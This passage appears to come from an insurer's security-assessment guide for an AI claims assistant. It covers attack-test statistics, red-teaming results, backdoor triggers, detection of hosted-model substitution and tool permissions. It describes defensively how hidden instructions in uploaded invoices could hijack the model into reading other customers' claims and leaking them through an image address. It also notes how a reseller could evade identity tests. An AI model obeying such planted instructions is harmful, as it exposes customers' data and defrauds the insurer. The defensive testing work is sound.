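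The insurer needs to keep the grading model, its instructions and its settings fixed, and have people audit its verdicts. The auditors should not see the grader's verdict before they give their own. It is better for them to read every case that the grader marked as a success and a random sample of the rest. A simple random sample of all cases would be inefficient, because real successes are rare and the auditors would read almost nothing but failed attacks.

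Suppose the grader marks 12 of 1,000 attacks as successful, and the auditors confirm 9. They then read 300 of the other 988 and find 2 successes that the grader missed. At that rate, the grader missed about 7 successes among the 988, so the estimated success rate is about 1.6% rather than the grader's 1.2%. The uncertainty is much larger than this correction. Finding 2 missed successes in 300 is also compatible with about 2% of the 988 being missed successes, which would bring the true rate close to 3%.

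An unaudited grader is most dangerous when it reports no successful attacks. If it catches only half of the attacks that succeed, that result is half as strong as it appears as evidence that the model resists attack.

### How many attempts are enough

If an attack fails in all n independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is roughly 3/n. This bound is the largest success rate p for which the chance of n failures, (1 − p)^n, is still at least 5%. An attack that fails in all 300 attempts could therefore have a true success rate of about 1%. VentureBeat reported, from the model's February 2026 system card, that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. By this rule, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

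If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. Showing with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 0.1% takes about 2,995 independent attempts with no successes.

Requiring a clean run also fails many good systems. If the limit is 1% and the assistant's true rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 attempts without a successful attack, so the insurer would usually reject an assistant that meets the limit. A longer test that permits a few successes is fairer. One success in 473 attempts, or two in 628, can also show a rate below 1%. The assessor must choose the number of attempts beforehand, because anyone who can keep adding attempts until the figures look good will eventually pass.

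Comparing two versions takes more cases than most people expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases. For 2% and 4%, that is about 1,140 per version. A team that runs 100 cases before and after a change could double its attack success rate and see nothing unusual.

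### When attempts are not independent

All of these formulas assume that one attempt reveals nothing about the next. Real tests often break this assumption.

If one of 100 attack wordings always works and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who repeats a single wording 100 times will most likely fail, while one who tries each wording once is certain to succeed. The formula wrongly gives 63% in both cases because it assumes that each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success.

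Published results show the same effect in milder form. CAISI ran five attack tasks against an agent and measured an average success rate of 57% on one attempt. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have passed 98% by the fifth, but the average had reached only 80% after 25. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface, without extra safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With independent attempts, the rate would have passed 99% by the 25th. In some cases, the attack evidently keeps failing however often the attacker repeats it.

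Repeated runs of one case give an assessor less information than new cases. In one of its tests of coding agents, Anthropic (September 2026) ran 61 prohibited and 61 permitted requests ten times each, which gave 610 runs on the prohibited requests. To estimate how many independent runs these are worth, statisticians divide the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per case and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same case. With ten runs per case and an illustrative correlation of 0.5, 610 runs are worth about 111 independent ones. With the model's randomness turned off, ρ is close to 1 and the repeats add almost nothing.

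Dependence between attempts can also make the outcome worse than the formulas predict. An attacker who learns from each failure becomes more likely to succeed. A wording that works can also spread until many customers use it in the same month, so the insurer could go two years with no successful attack and then have fifty.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test set contains known attacks, usually devised against an older model. Developers train their models against known attacks, and the insurer's own team will adjust its prompt template until the model passes, so the score improves faster than security does.

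In a January 2025 exercise, CAISI staff tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest attack included in the framework succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random sample of tasks from AgentDojo's simulated office. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks they had held back.

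The results on the held-back tasks show that the attackers had not merely tuned their wording to the tasks they could see. The new attacks also worked in the framework's three other settings (travel, banking and workplace chat). An attacker may therefore need little knowledge of the target system.

CAISI also found that the 57% average obscured differences between the five tasks. Sending a harmless email counted as much as running a malicious program, which could give the attacker control of the whole computer. Attacks often succeeded in running the program. They succeeded much less often at the most elaborate task, in which the agent stole files and demanded a ransom, but CAISI warns against ignoring that task for that reason. The insurer should likewise report a separate rate for each goal.

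Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, and newer models do much better, but they still don't resist every attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model, and success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and met set criteria for concealing it, so a looser definition could only have raised the rates. The competitors could see the full conversation, which an insurer's customer can't.

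In the competition, attacks that beat the most robust models worked on others 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on strong ones. So if an insurer builds its test set from attacks collected on a weak model, almost any better model will look safe. A model's general ability was a poor guide to its resistance; its family and training method mattered more. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that an earlier CAISI evaluation found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than the leading American ones. This matters to the insurer because DeepSeek publishes its weights, which makes its models natural candidates for self-hosting.

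Gray Swan, which ran the competition, has turned the best attacks into a benchmark. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on many models. Anthropic published results in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a model it has since followed with Fable 5.2. The results give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

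| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not stated | not stated | 9.2% |
| Most other developers' models | not stated | not stated | 24% to 53% |

The differences are too large to dismiss, even though Anthropic published them about its own product. Gray Swan ran the tests. The Claude models had no special protection against injection, but they did have Anthropic's standard filters, which sent 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model. Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitions had not targeted, because attackers tailor their attacks to the models they are given. The table therefore compares models on attacks developed against other models, and gives the insurer little evidence of what someone could do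 by working on Fable 5.1 for a week.

An attack's chance of success also depends on where the agent works. After 15 attempts, attackers had beaten Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through its screen, but in only 0.3% of coding cases and 0.0% of cases where it used tools. The claims assistant uses tools, so this result is encouraging for the hosted fallback if the provider offers a model of this quality. We can't infer anything from it about the self-hosted main model.

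Anthropic warns that fixed benchmarks can give a false sense of security, and it uses an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attacks as it goes. It also points out that such tests give the attacker an advantage, because a real attacker doesn't know the target system and risks detection with every attempt. Attackers face much the same limits at the insurer. A customer sees only the final payment, perhaps weeks later, and every failed attempt leaves a doctored document with a name on it. But the main model is open-weight, so a patient fraudster can download it and practise privately with unlimited attempts, though without the adapter and the prompt template.

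The insurer therefore needs an adaptive test alongside its fixed set. Two or three testers get a copy of the whole assistant and a fixed amount of time, say ten working days. They develop attacks on half of the test claims and test them on the other half, as CAISI did. The insurer then adds the successful attacks to the fixed set for testing later versions.

*C11 Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance*, a March 2026 draft of the robustness chapter in OWASP's AISVS, puts adaptive attacks and checks for evaluation awareness at Level 3. The insurer planned to apply Level 3 only in the chapters on inputs, agents and MCP, so it would miss both. It should add them, because without an adaptive test the most important number in its assessment comes from old attacks.

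### Backdoors need separate treatment

The 3/n rule applies only to inputs like those in the test, and whoever plants a backdoor chooses a trigger that testers are unlikely to type. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and 3,000 ordinary claims will almost certainly not contain it. The adaptive testers don't help much either, because they search for wordings that persuade the model, and a trigger doesn't have to be persuasive.

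Researchers have tried to find backdoors by searching for inputs that cause a sudden change in behaviour, and by looking for unusual activity inside the model. Both approaches have found backdoors that researchers planted as tests. Detection is easier in these experiments than in a real assessment, because the researchers know what kind of backdoor to expect. A scan that finds nothing doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor. Methods that examine the inside of a model also require its weights, so an assessor can't use them on the hosted fallback.

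At Level 2 of OWASP's draft chapter on robustness, external documents pass through anomaly detection before the model reads them, and the organisation measures how often the detector blocks harmless ones. At Level 3, testers also attack the detector with inputs designed to evade it. A detector might catch an odd string of characters in an invoice, but it would probably miss a trigger that looks normal, such as the name of a particular garage.

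The insurer can narrow the search by asking who could have planted a trigger and what they could later get the model to read. For the adapter, that means past customers and the contractor. The data team can search the training claims for garages, phrases or document layouts that appear with unusually high payments, and the assessor can put the suspicious ones into otherwise identical test claims. The assessor can also run the same claims with and without the adapter and read those where the proposed payment changes most. These checks could find a crude backdoor that pays out for a particular garage. They would be unlikely to find a carefully designed one in the main model, so the insurer has to restrict the model's permissions to limit what it can do if hijacked.

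### Testing again after compression or fine-tuning

Compression and fine-tuning both change a model's behaviour, so the developer's published results apply only to the original model. Quantisation, a form of compression, rounds the weights, and nobody can tell in advance whether this will affect summaries, refusals or both. Fine-tuning on examples in which the model always does the task can make it more likely to follow any instruction it reads. The insurer's adapter was trained on past claims that ended in a payment or a rejection, and perhaps none of them showed a model ignoring an instruction in an invoice.

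At Level 2, OWASP's draft chapter on model changes has organisations repeat the same test suite on a compressed model before deployment and record the results separately for that exact version. The insurer should apply this rule to adapters as well, testing the quantised model with the adapter and prompt template in place because its handlers will use that combination.

Comparing the old and new versions can take far fewer than 1,140 cases each if the assessor runs the same cases on both. The assessor counts only the cases whose result changed, because the others don't show which version is safer. If six attacks that used to fail now succeed and none has changed the other way, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about 3% of the time. If the model's answers vary between runs, the assessor should first repeat the changed cases to see which changes are real.

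### Pass limits for the claims assistant

The limit set for an attack's success rate should depend on the harm the attack would cause. If the insurer receives 100,000 claims a year and one in 500 contains a hidden instruction, it faces 200 attacks a year. At a success rate of 1%, two of them would raise a proposed payment, and a handler might still notice. If each added €3,000, the insurer would lose at most €6,000 a year, which is probably less than it loses to ordinary exaggerated claims. A 1% success rate for leaks would expose two customers' records every year, possibly with medical letters. At 0.1%, the insurer could expect one leak in five years. These inputs are guesses, and the fraud department should replace them with its own figures.

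| Attacker's goal | Highest acceptable success rate | Attempts needed if none succeeds | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the standing instructions | 5% | 59 | They contain no customer data or passwords |
| Raise a proposed payment | 1% | 299 | A handler reviews it, and the insurer can try to recover the money |
| Write a false note in a claim | 0.5% | 598 | The note arrives before a handler sees it, but staff can correct it |
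| Reveal another customer's data or send claim data outside | 0.1% | 2,995 | Nobody can undo a leak |

The limits are for Tier 3 and apply to the 95% upper bound, not the observed rate. For Tier 2, where at most one factor scores high, the insurer could use 1% for leaks and 5% for everything else. The insurer sets a 5% limit for over-refusal, because a handler who gets no summary has to write one, which takes time but harms nobody. The assistant meets that limit if it refuses at most 16 of 500 harmless claims.

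The 0.1% limit is somewhat doubtful because few teams can write 2,995 attacks that really differ from each other. A run made of variations on 100 ideas is much weaker evidence than the table implies. For leaks, the insurer should therefore rely mainly on the controls behind CON-01 and OUT-01, which cover the database and the handler's screen, and use the attack test to estimate how often those controls will have to stop a leak.

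The adaptive test needs a different rule, because its result depends on the testers' skill. The insurer holds the assistant if the testers get any customer's data out of the complete system. It also does so if a single wording raises the payment in more than 10% of the held-back claims, since a fraudster could sell such a reliable wording.

Suppose the assistant raises the payment in 11 of 628 cases (1.8%) on its first run, and so fails. The claims IT team rewrites the prompt template and reports that the assistant no longer raises the payment in any of those cases. The team could see the cases while it worked, so the assessor repeats the test with 628 new ones that the team has not seen.

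## Assessing hosted models that cannot be inspected

The insurer can run its attack tests on the hosted fallback through the provider's interface, but not its file checks, because it never receives a file to hash, scan or convert. The insurer also has no record of the model's training, and the provider can change the model without notice.

The hosted-model module needs items of its own to cover what the insurer doesn't know about the model. If the assessor only marked the five model-file items "not applicable", the hosted model would have fewer open items than the self-hosted one, although the insurer knows much less about it.

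*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that a customer buys an endpoint, meaning one provider's running service for a model, rather than the model itself. Endpoints for the same model differ between providers and change over time, so a test of the model at one provider is only partial evidence about it at another.

### What the insurer can test, and what it can't

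OWASP points out that the customer and the host share responsibility for a hosted component's controls. For each requirement, the insurer therefore has to decide how to find out whether the fallback meets it.

| Requirement | How the insurer deals with it |
|---|---|
| The model resists instructions hidden in uploads | Tests it with the cases used on the main model |
| The model still behaves as it did when assessed | Tests it by sending the same short prompts at intervals |
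| The provider deletes claims text on time and doesn't train on it | Takes the provider's word, backed by a contract and an audit report |
| Few of the provider's staff can read claims text | Takes the provider's word, backed by an audit report |
| Nobody poisoned the training data | Takes the provider's word, usually without evidence |
| The model has no backdoor | Limits what a hijacked model can do |
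| A breach at the provider exposes little | Sends less data |

*Information Leaked To Hosted Model*, guidance from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, describes a "two-way trust boundary", meaning that by default a firm can trust neither what it sends nor what it gets back. The insurer is already well protected against bad answers, because CON-01 and OUT-01, the limits on the database and the handler's screen, work the same way whichever model wrote the answer. The claims text it sends is much less protected, because no setting on the insurer's own servers can delete a copy held by someone else.

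Some providers restrict attack testing in their terms of use, so the insurer should get written permission before it sends thousands of doctored invoices.

### What a provider's documents show

Providers usually answer security questions with documents. The table lists documents about the model's behaviour first, then those about the company.

| Evidence | Assessor | Scope to check | Date to check | Evidence on injection | Evidence on data handling |
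|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government pre-release test | A public institute | Whether it covers hijacking of agents | The version tested, which may differ from the one released | Strong if it covers hijacking, otherwise none | None |
| System card | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | The exact model, and which safeguards were on | Release of that version | Fairly strong if it reports injection tests | Very little |
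| Security audit report (SOC 2 Type 2) | An accounting firm | Services covered, subcontractors left out, failures found | The period covered, and the gap since | None | Strong |
| Entry in CSA's STAR register | The provider at Level 1; an outside assessor at Level 2 | The service named in the entry | Last update | Very weak | Weak at Level 1, fair at Level 2 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | The products and offices in the scope statement | Expiry and latest yearly check | Very weak | Weak |
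| Audit under the White House accord | An auditor the company hires | Not settled in early December 2026 | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how the provider manages AI risks, so it provides little information about injection. An audit based on the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) is limited in much the same way, because it evaluates how a developer has implemented its controls.

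In a Type 1 SOC 2 report, the auditor judges the design of the controls on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, so a Type 2 report is much better evidence about deletion and staff access. The assessor has to read the scope section, because a report for January to June 2026 doesn't cover a service that the provider launched in September.

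Government tests are more independent than system cards, but they rarely cover what an insurer needs to know. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, covering biology, cyberattacks, software development and safeguards against misuse. These tests reveal very little about how the model would handle a doctored invoice. CAISI's hijacking tests of the same model would have been more useful to an insurer, but they came after release.

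The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026, may eventually produce better evidence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know what the standards require. Until a report with a stated scope is available, having an auditor under the accord should not count in a provider's favour in the pre-production assessment.

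The quality of outside assessors is also hard to judge. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, but called the market nascent and said third-party firms made up a relatively small part of it. The field also still lacks specifications for top-tier attack testing, which the experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked second for cost-effectiveness among the things it has yet to produce. Two auditors can therefore both report that they "red-teamed" a model after doing very different amounts of work. The insurer should ask how many attempts they made, on which version, and with which safeguards on.

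### The AISVS requirements

The AISVS chapter on model changes has four requirements for hosted models. The table follows the April 2026 draft of that chapter, *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*.

| Draft number | Level | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5.1 | 1 | List each hosted model's provider, endpoint, identifier, version where available, and any fallback or routing |
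| 3.5.2 | 2 | Repeat the security evaluation after a change of provider, model, version or routing, before continuing high-risk use |
| 3.5.3 | 2 | Log the exact model identifier the provider returns, or record that it returned none |
| 3.5.4 | 3 | Refuse to continue, or require explicit approval, when the provider discloses too little about the model's identity or changes |

*C03 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, a Japanese edition of an earlier draft, has the same wording and levels for all four, which suggests that the text is stable. But OWASP cut many requirements before it released version 1.0, so the assessor should check the numbers, levels and wording in the released chapter before quoting them in a contract.

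Many providers offer both a general model name, which points to the current version, and a dated name for one fixed version. An inventory row with only the general name is an easy but poor way to meet the inventory requirement, because it will look correct for years while the model behind it changes several times.

The provider's software writes the model identifier in each reply, so logging it reveals a change only if the provider updates the identifier. The identifier also arrives with the answer, after the claims text has left the insurer. To avoid sending a claim to an unknown model, the gateway can first send a harmless request and check the identifier in the reply.

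The re-evaluation rule only works if the insurer knows that something has changed. The insurer therefore needs a way to detect changes from outside when the provider doesn't announce them.

### Detecting a change from outside

Rerunning a benchmark is a poor way to check whether a hosted model has been changed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) compared models with quantised copies of themselves and found benchmark scores so close that an auditor could hardly tell them apart. Newer methods look for small shifts in the model's word choices.

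In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in hosted models using the probabilities that some providers return with each token. During a study lasting more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and compared the average probabilities from one day to the next. They flagged 37 likely changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint has about a 58% chance of changing at least once in a year (1 − e^−0.86), if changes occur independently.

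The rate varied widely between providers. Fireworks had 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. Those 19 were observed for a combined total of only 6.9 years, so a true rate of about 0.4 per endpoint per year is still possible. Nobody knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were false alarms, because none of the providers the researchers contacted confirmed a change. Two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

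In laboratory tests on deliberately altered small models, the method had an AUC of 0.915. AUC is the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The main obstacle is access, because only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities the method needs.

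*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only text. It looks for prompts on which two possible first words are almost exactly tied. With randomness set to its minimum, the model sometimes returns one word and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, so the model then returns the same word every time. The method reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year. The researchers found suitable prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints. They couldn't use the method on two others because the provider hid the model's reasoning, which included the first word.

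They also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them. The company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Customers who used the old name kept getting answers, and only those who read the changelog knew why the answers had changed. The insurer should assign someone to read its provider's changelog.

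A hosted model can also change by accident. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected the problem. At the peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

#### Checking which model answers

Detecting a change doesn't show whether the model was the right one to begin with. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) test whether a service provides the right model by using five prompts that ask it to pick from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the auditor asks each question 50 times and compares the counts with 1,000 answers per question from a source known to serve the right model.

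The evaluation covered all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another. For the four claimed models analysed in detail, the test gave the right verdict in more than 99.5% of audits. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. Only one of the 16 cases for each claimed model was an honest endpoint, so the 99.5% figure is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 8%. The test's target false-alarm rate is 5%, which would mean about 18 false alarms a year for an insurer that ran it daily.

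An alarm doesn't prove substitution either, because harmless changes of settings, such as a new system prompt, also set off the test for some models. A dishonest reseller could also evade the test by recognising the five questions and sending only those to the genuine model.

Substitution is harder to catch when the provider uses a different model for only a small share of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for the provider's settings, and counts the answers that still look out of place. On 26 endpoints that served the claimed model, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. That figure excludes endpoints that used 4-bit weights, added their own system prompts or ignored the requested randomness setting.

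With 200 requests, the method detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the worst setting, where an older release from the developer's own platform replaced the current one, it detected none of the 10% substitutions and only 7% of the 25% ones. The method needs the claimed model's weights, so it can't check a closed model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test with the same limitation, because it compares the endpoint with a genuine copy that the auditor runs.

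| Method | What the auditor needs | Reported errors | Use on a closed fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability tracking | Token probabilities from the provider | AUC 0.915 | Only if the provider returns them |
| Tied first words | Text, and control of the randomness setting | AUC 0.9 | Yes, if the first word is visible |
| Favourite choices | Text, and a trusted source of the same model | Over 99.5% correct for four claimed models | Yes |
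| *API-TAIL* | Text, and the model's weights | At most 6.9% false alarms; many misses in some settings | No |

The worst results come from unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, checked 24 endpoints at three services that resold well-known models without documenting where their answers came from. Eleven failed an identity check and three more deviated substantially. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. These results are a good reason to reject a cheap intermediary that can't name its source, but they don't apply to an ordinary commercial contract with a developer or a large cloud company.

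### Contract terms

A contract can give the insurer time and information that no outside test provides, though it can't make a model resist injection. The insurer set the periods below itself.

| Term | What the insurer asks for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of change | 30 days' written notice | The adaptive attack test alone takes ten working days |
| Pinned version | A dated version that the provider won't replace | Test results apply only to the version tested |
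| Retirement date | At least six months' warning, and an error message afterwards | A redirected name would send claims to an untested model |
| Data retention | A fixed deletion date, no training on claims text, and named storage locations | The insurer can't check or delete copies itself |
| Incident notice | A report within 24 hours | GDPR generally gives the insurer 72 hours to notify its regulator once it knows of a breach |

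The definition of "change" deserves the lawyers' closest attention. A provider can leave a pinned version's weights unchanged and still alter its filters, its hidden system prompt, its numerical precision or the data centre that handles the request. Any of these could affect how the fallback treats a doctored invoice, so the notice clause should name them.

Retention clauses often have exceptions. A provider may promise not to store prompts but keep some for weeks to investigate misuse. FINOS's *Hosted-provider data-handling exposure* lists missing retention limits, missing guarantees of secure deletion, and a lack of transparent encryption among the causes of exposure. The insurer should ask whether the deletion date also covers backups and misuse logs.

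The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tell auditors to confirm that contracts state the audit requirements for vendors and that the customer regularly verifies where its data is held. OWASP suggests citing individual AISVS requirements when evaluating vendors, which is more precise than asking for "industry-standard security". If a large provider refuses to change its standard terms for one insurer, the assessor records the missing term as an unmet requirement, and the insurer has to make up for it by sending less data or using the fallback less.

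### The insurer's fallback

The contractor's adapter works only with the self-hosted model, so the assistant behaves differently when the hosted fallback takes over. In the test environment, the assessor forces all traffic to the hosted model and repeats the full attack test. The same limits should apply even though the fallback runs only at busy times, because a fraudster who suspected it was easier to fool could trigger it by submitting a flood of claims.

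Suppose the provider offers a dated version, a system card with prompt injection results and a current SOC 2 Type 2 report, but keeps requests for 30 days to check for misuse. The insurer could hold claims that include medical letters until its own servers are free, and remove payment details from the claims it sends to the provider. That would lower the fallback's data sensitivity score from high to medium. The fallback would stay in Tier 3, because customers still write much of its input and nobody can undo a leak.

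The insurer should also adopt the Level 3 rule on undisclosed models, which was not in the chapters it originally chose. This precaution causes little disruption, since refusing to use the fallback only makes some handlers wait.

| Item | Requirement | Pass condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOS-02 | The inventory names the fallback's provider, endpoint, dated version and the load at which it takes over | The row matches the gateway's settings | AISVS draft 3.5.1 |
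| HOS-03 | The gateway logs the identifier in every reply | 50 test requests produce 50 entries, including "none returned" where that applies | AISVS draft 3.5.3 |
| HOS-04 | A new or missing identifier stops claims traffic | The gateway blocks claims after a simulated reply of each kind | AISVS draft 3.5.2 and 3.5.4 |
| HOS-05 | Medical letters and payment details never reach the provider | The outgoing log for 50 test claims contains none of the planted details | Insurer's own |
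| HOS-06 | The contract contains the five terms | The signed text has all five, and "change" covers filters, prompts and precision | Insurer's own |
| HOS-07 | A weekly check compares the fallback with its behaviour when assessed | The log has no gap over seven days, and someone has investigated every alarm | Insurer's own |

For HOS-07, the insurer can use the method of Miao and colleagues. Because the insurer buys directly from the developer and has no second source to compare with, it records 5,000 answers during the assessment as the reference. A year of weekly checks costs about $2.50 at the highest price they report. With the threshold set at 1% instead of 5%, the insurer can expect a false alarm about once every two years. Most substitutions should still trigger an alarm, since even the hardest pair to tell apart in the study had an average p-value of about 0.005.

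A change in the colours the model picks doesn't show that it has become easier to fool, so after an alarm the insurer should repeat the check the same day and, if that fails too, run a new attack test. The weekly check could also miss an important change, such as the provider relaxing a filter that blocks suspicious documents, because the model would probably still pick the same colours. The insurer should therefore send the model a small sample of its doctored invoices each month, even when the weekly checks raise no alarm.

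## Assessing agents, tools and connectors

The attack tests estimate how often someone can fool the models behind the claims assistant, but not how much harm a fooled model can do. That harm depends on the tools the model can call and the permissions those tools have. The insurer controls most of these tools and permissions, so an assessor can list them, cut them back and test the limits that remain.

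### Secure components in an insecure combination

The assembled claims assistant meets all three conditions for stealing data, although no single component does. An attacker's text can get in, the assistant can access private data, and data can get out.

| Component | Brings in outsiders' text | Reaches private data | Sends data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval store | Yes, in customers' uploads | Only the open claim's uploads | No |
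| Connector to the claims database | Yes, in descriptions that customers wrote | Yes, every claim | No |
| Handler's screen | No | No | Yes, when it loads an image |
| Assembled assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Components that work as intended and pass their own assessments can still leak data when combined. Suppose a customer uploads an invoice with a hidden instruction to look up a neighbour's claim. The retrieval store correctly returns the invoice because it belongs to the open claim. The model follows the instruction and requests the neighbour's claim, which the connector is allowed to read. The model then writes an image address containing the neighbour's details into its summary. To load the image, the handler's screen sends that address, including the details, to the attacker's server.

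Breaking one link stops this attack, and two checklist items already do so. CON-01 limits the connector to the open claim, and OUT-01 stops the screen from loading images. But a later addition can reopen the route. The number of routes to check is the number of sources of outsiders' text times the number of private data stores times the number of exits. With three sources, two stores and one exit, the assessor has six routes to check. A new tool that looks up repair prices on a public website adds a second exit, because the search terms can carry data, doubling the routes to twelve. The team adding the tool would probably see only a harmless price lookup, so adding any tool should also trigger a reassessment of the assembled assistant.

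### Tracing permissions

The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third among AI security priorities. Gekker and colleagues disclose that one of them co-founded a company that develops oversight tools for agents. The basic analysis doesn't need a special product, though.

The assessor starts by listing every tool and permission from the running system rather than the design documents. An MCP server returns a list of its tools in response to a standard request, and a database can list the rights of the connector's account. The assessor needs both lists because the account may have rights that no tool uses, and an attacker who takes over the connector itself would have those too.

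| Tool | What it can do now | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Read a claim | Read any claim | Read the open claim |
| Search claims | Search all customers' claims by name | Nothing, if other software supplies the customer's history |
| Write a note | Write in any claim | Write in the open claim, labelled as the assistant's |
| Propose a payment | Set any amount and bank account on any claim | Set an amount on the open claim, up to the policy limit |
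| Delete a note | Delete any note | Nothing; the tool came with the connector |

Next, the assessor traces which data can influence which actions. In the claims assistant, the model reads the uploads before it chooses a tool, so a customer's text can influence the use of every tool on the list. The ways data can leave the system take more work to find. If staff paste the assistant's summary into a letter to the customer, data can leave in that letter even though the assistant has no email tool. The assessor therefore follows each output until it reaches a person or another organisation.

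The insurer then removes whatever the task doesn't need. The search tool is the hardest to remove because the assistant is supposed to consider the customer's earlier claims. Ordinary software can attach a short history of dates, claim types and amounts when the handler opens the claim, so the model doesn't need to search. The insurer can also remove the right to set a bank account without affecting the task. A fooled model could then still propose too large a payment, but it couldn't send the money to someone else.

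Permissions tend to expand again as teams add features. Government agencies including CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, call this privilege creep in joint guidance on agents, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. An assessor can spot it by comparing a dated list of approved permissions with the live system.

### Working out the worst case

The last step is to assume that the model always does what the attacker wants. One doctored invoice can then expose as many claims as the connector is allowed to read, or as many as it can read before something stops it, whichever is fewer.

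Suppose the database holds 500,000 claims and each call reads or writes one claim. The table compares a connector that can reach all claims, the same connector with a cap of 40 calls per task, and a connector limited to the open claim.

| Result | All claims, no cap | All claims, 40 calls per task | Open claim only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other customers' claims that one invoice can expose | 500,000 | 40 | 0 |
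| Claims in which one invoice can place false notes | 500,000 | 40 | 1 |
| Expected exposures per year at a 0.1% success rate | 100,000 | 8 | 0 |

The last row uses the insurer's guess of 200 attacks a year and its 0.1% limit for leaks, which together give 0.2 successful attacks a year. That limit seemed strict when each leak exposed one customer, but with the unrestricted connector it allows an average of 100,000 exposed claims a year. Most years would pass without a leak, and an occasional year would be disastrous. A real attacker would run into obstacles before extracting the whole database, such as how much text fits in an image address, but these weren't designed as protection, so the assessor shouldn't count on them.

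The zero for the narrow connector applies only to other claims. A motor claim may contain the other driver's address or an injured passenger's medical letter, so the connector should also hide any fields the summary doesn't need.

The zero also depends on how the database identifies the open claim. If the model supplies the claim number, a fooled model can supply a different one. In a safer design, the claims software issues a short-lived token when the handler opens a claim. The token is signed data that names the handler and the claim. The connector attaches it to each request without showing it to the model, and the database rejects any request that doesn't match the token.

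### What AISVS requires of agents and connectors

The table summarises the main AISVS requirements on agents and MCP and adds the insurer's own tests. It draws on Beard's summary of version 1.0 and on a pre-release draft of the agent chapter, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*.

| Subject | What the organisation must do | Test on the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Give each agent its own identity instead of reusing a person's login | The database log names both the assistant and the handler for 20 requests |
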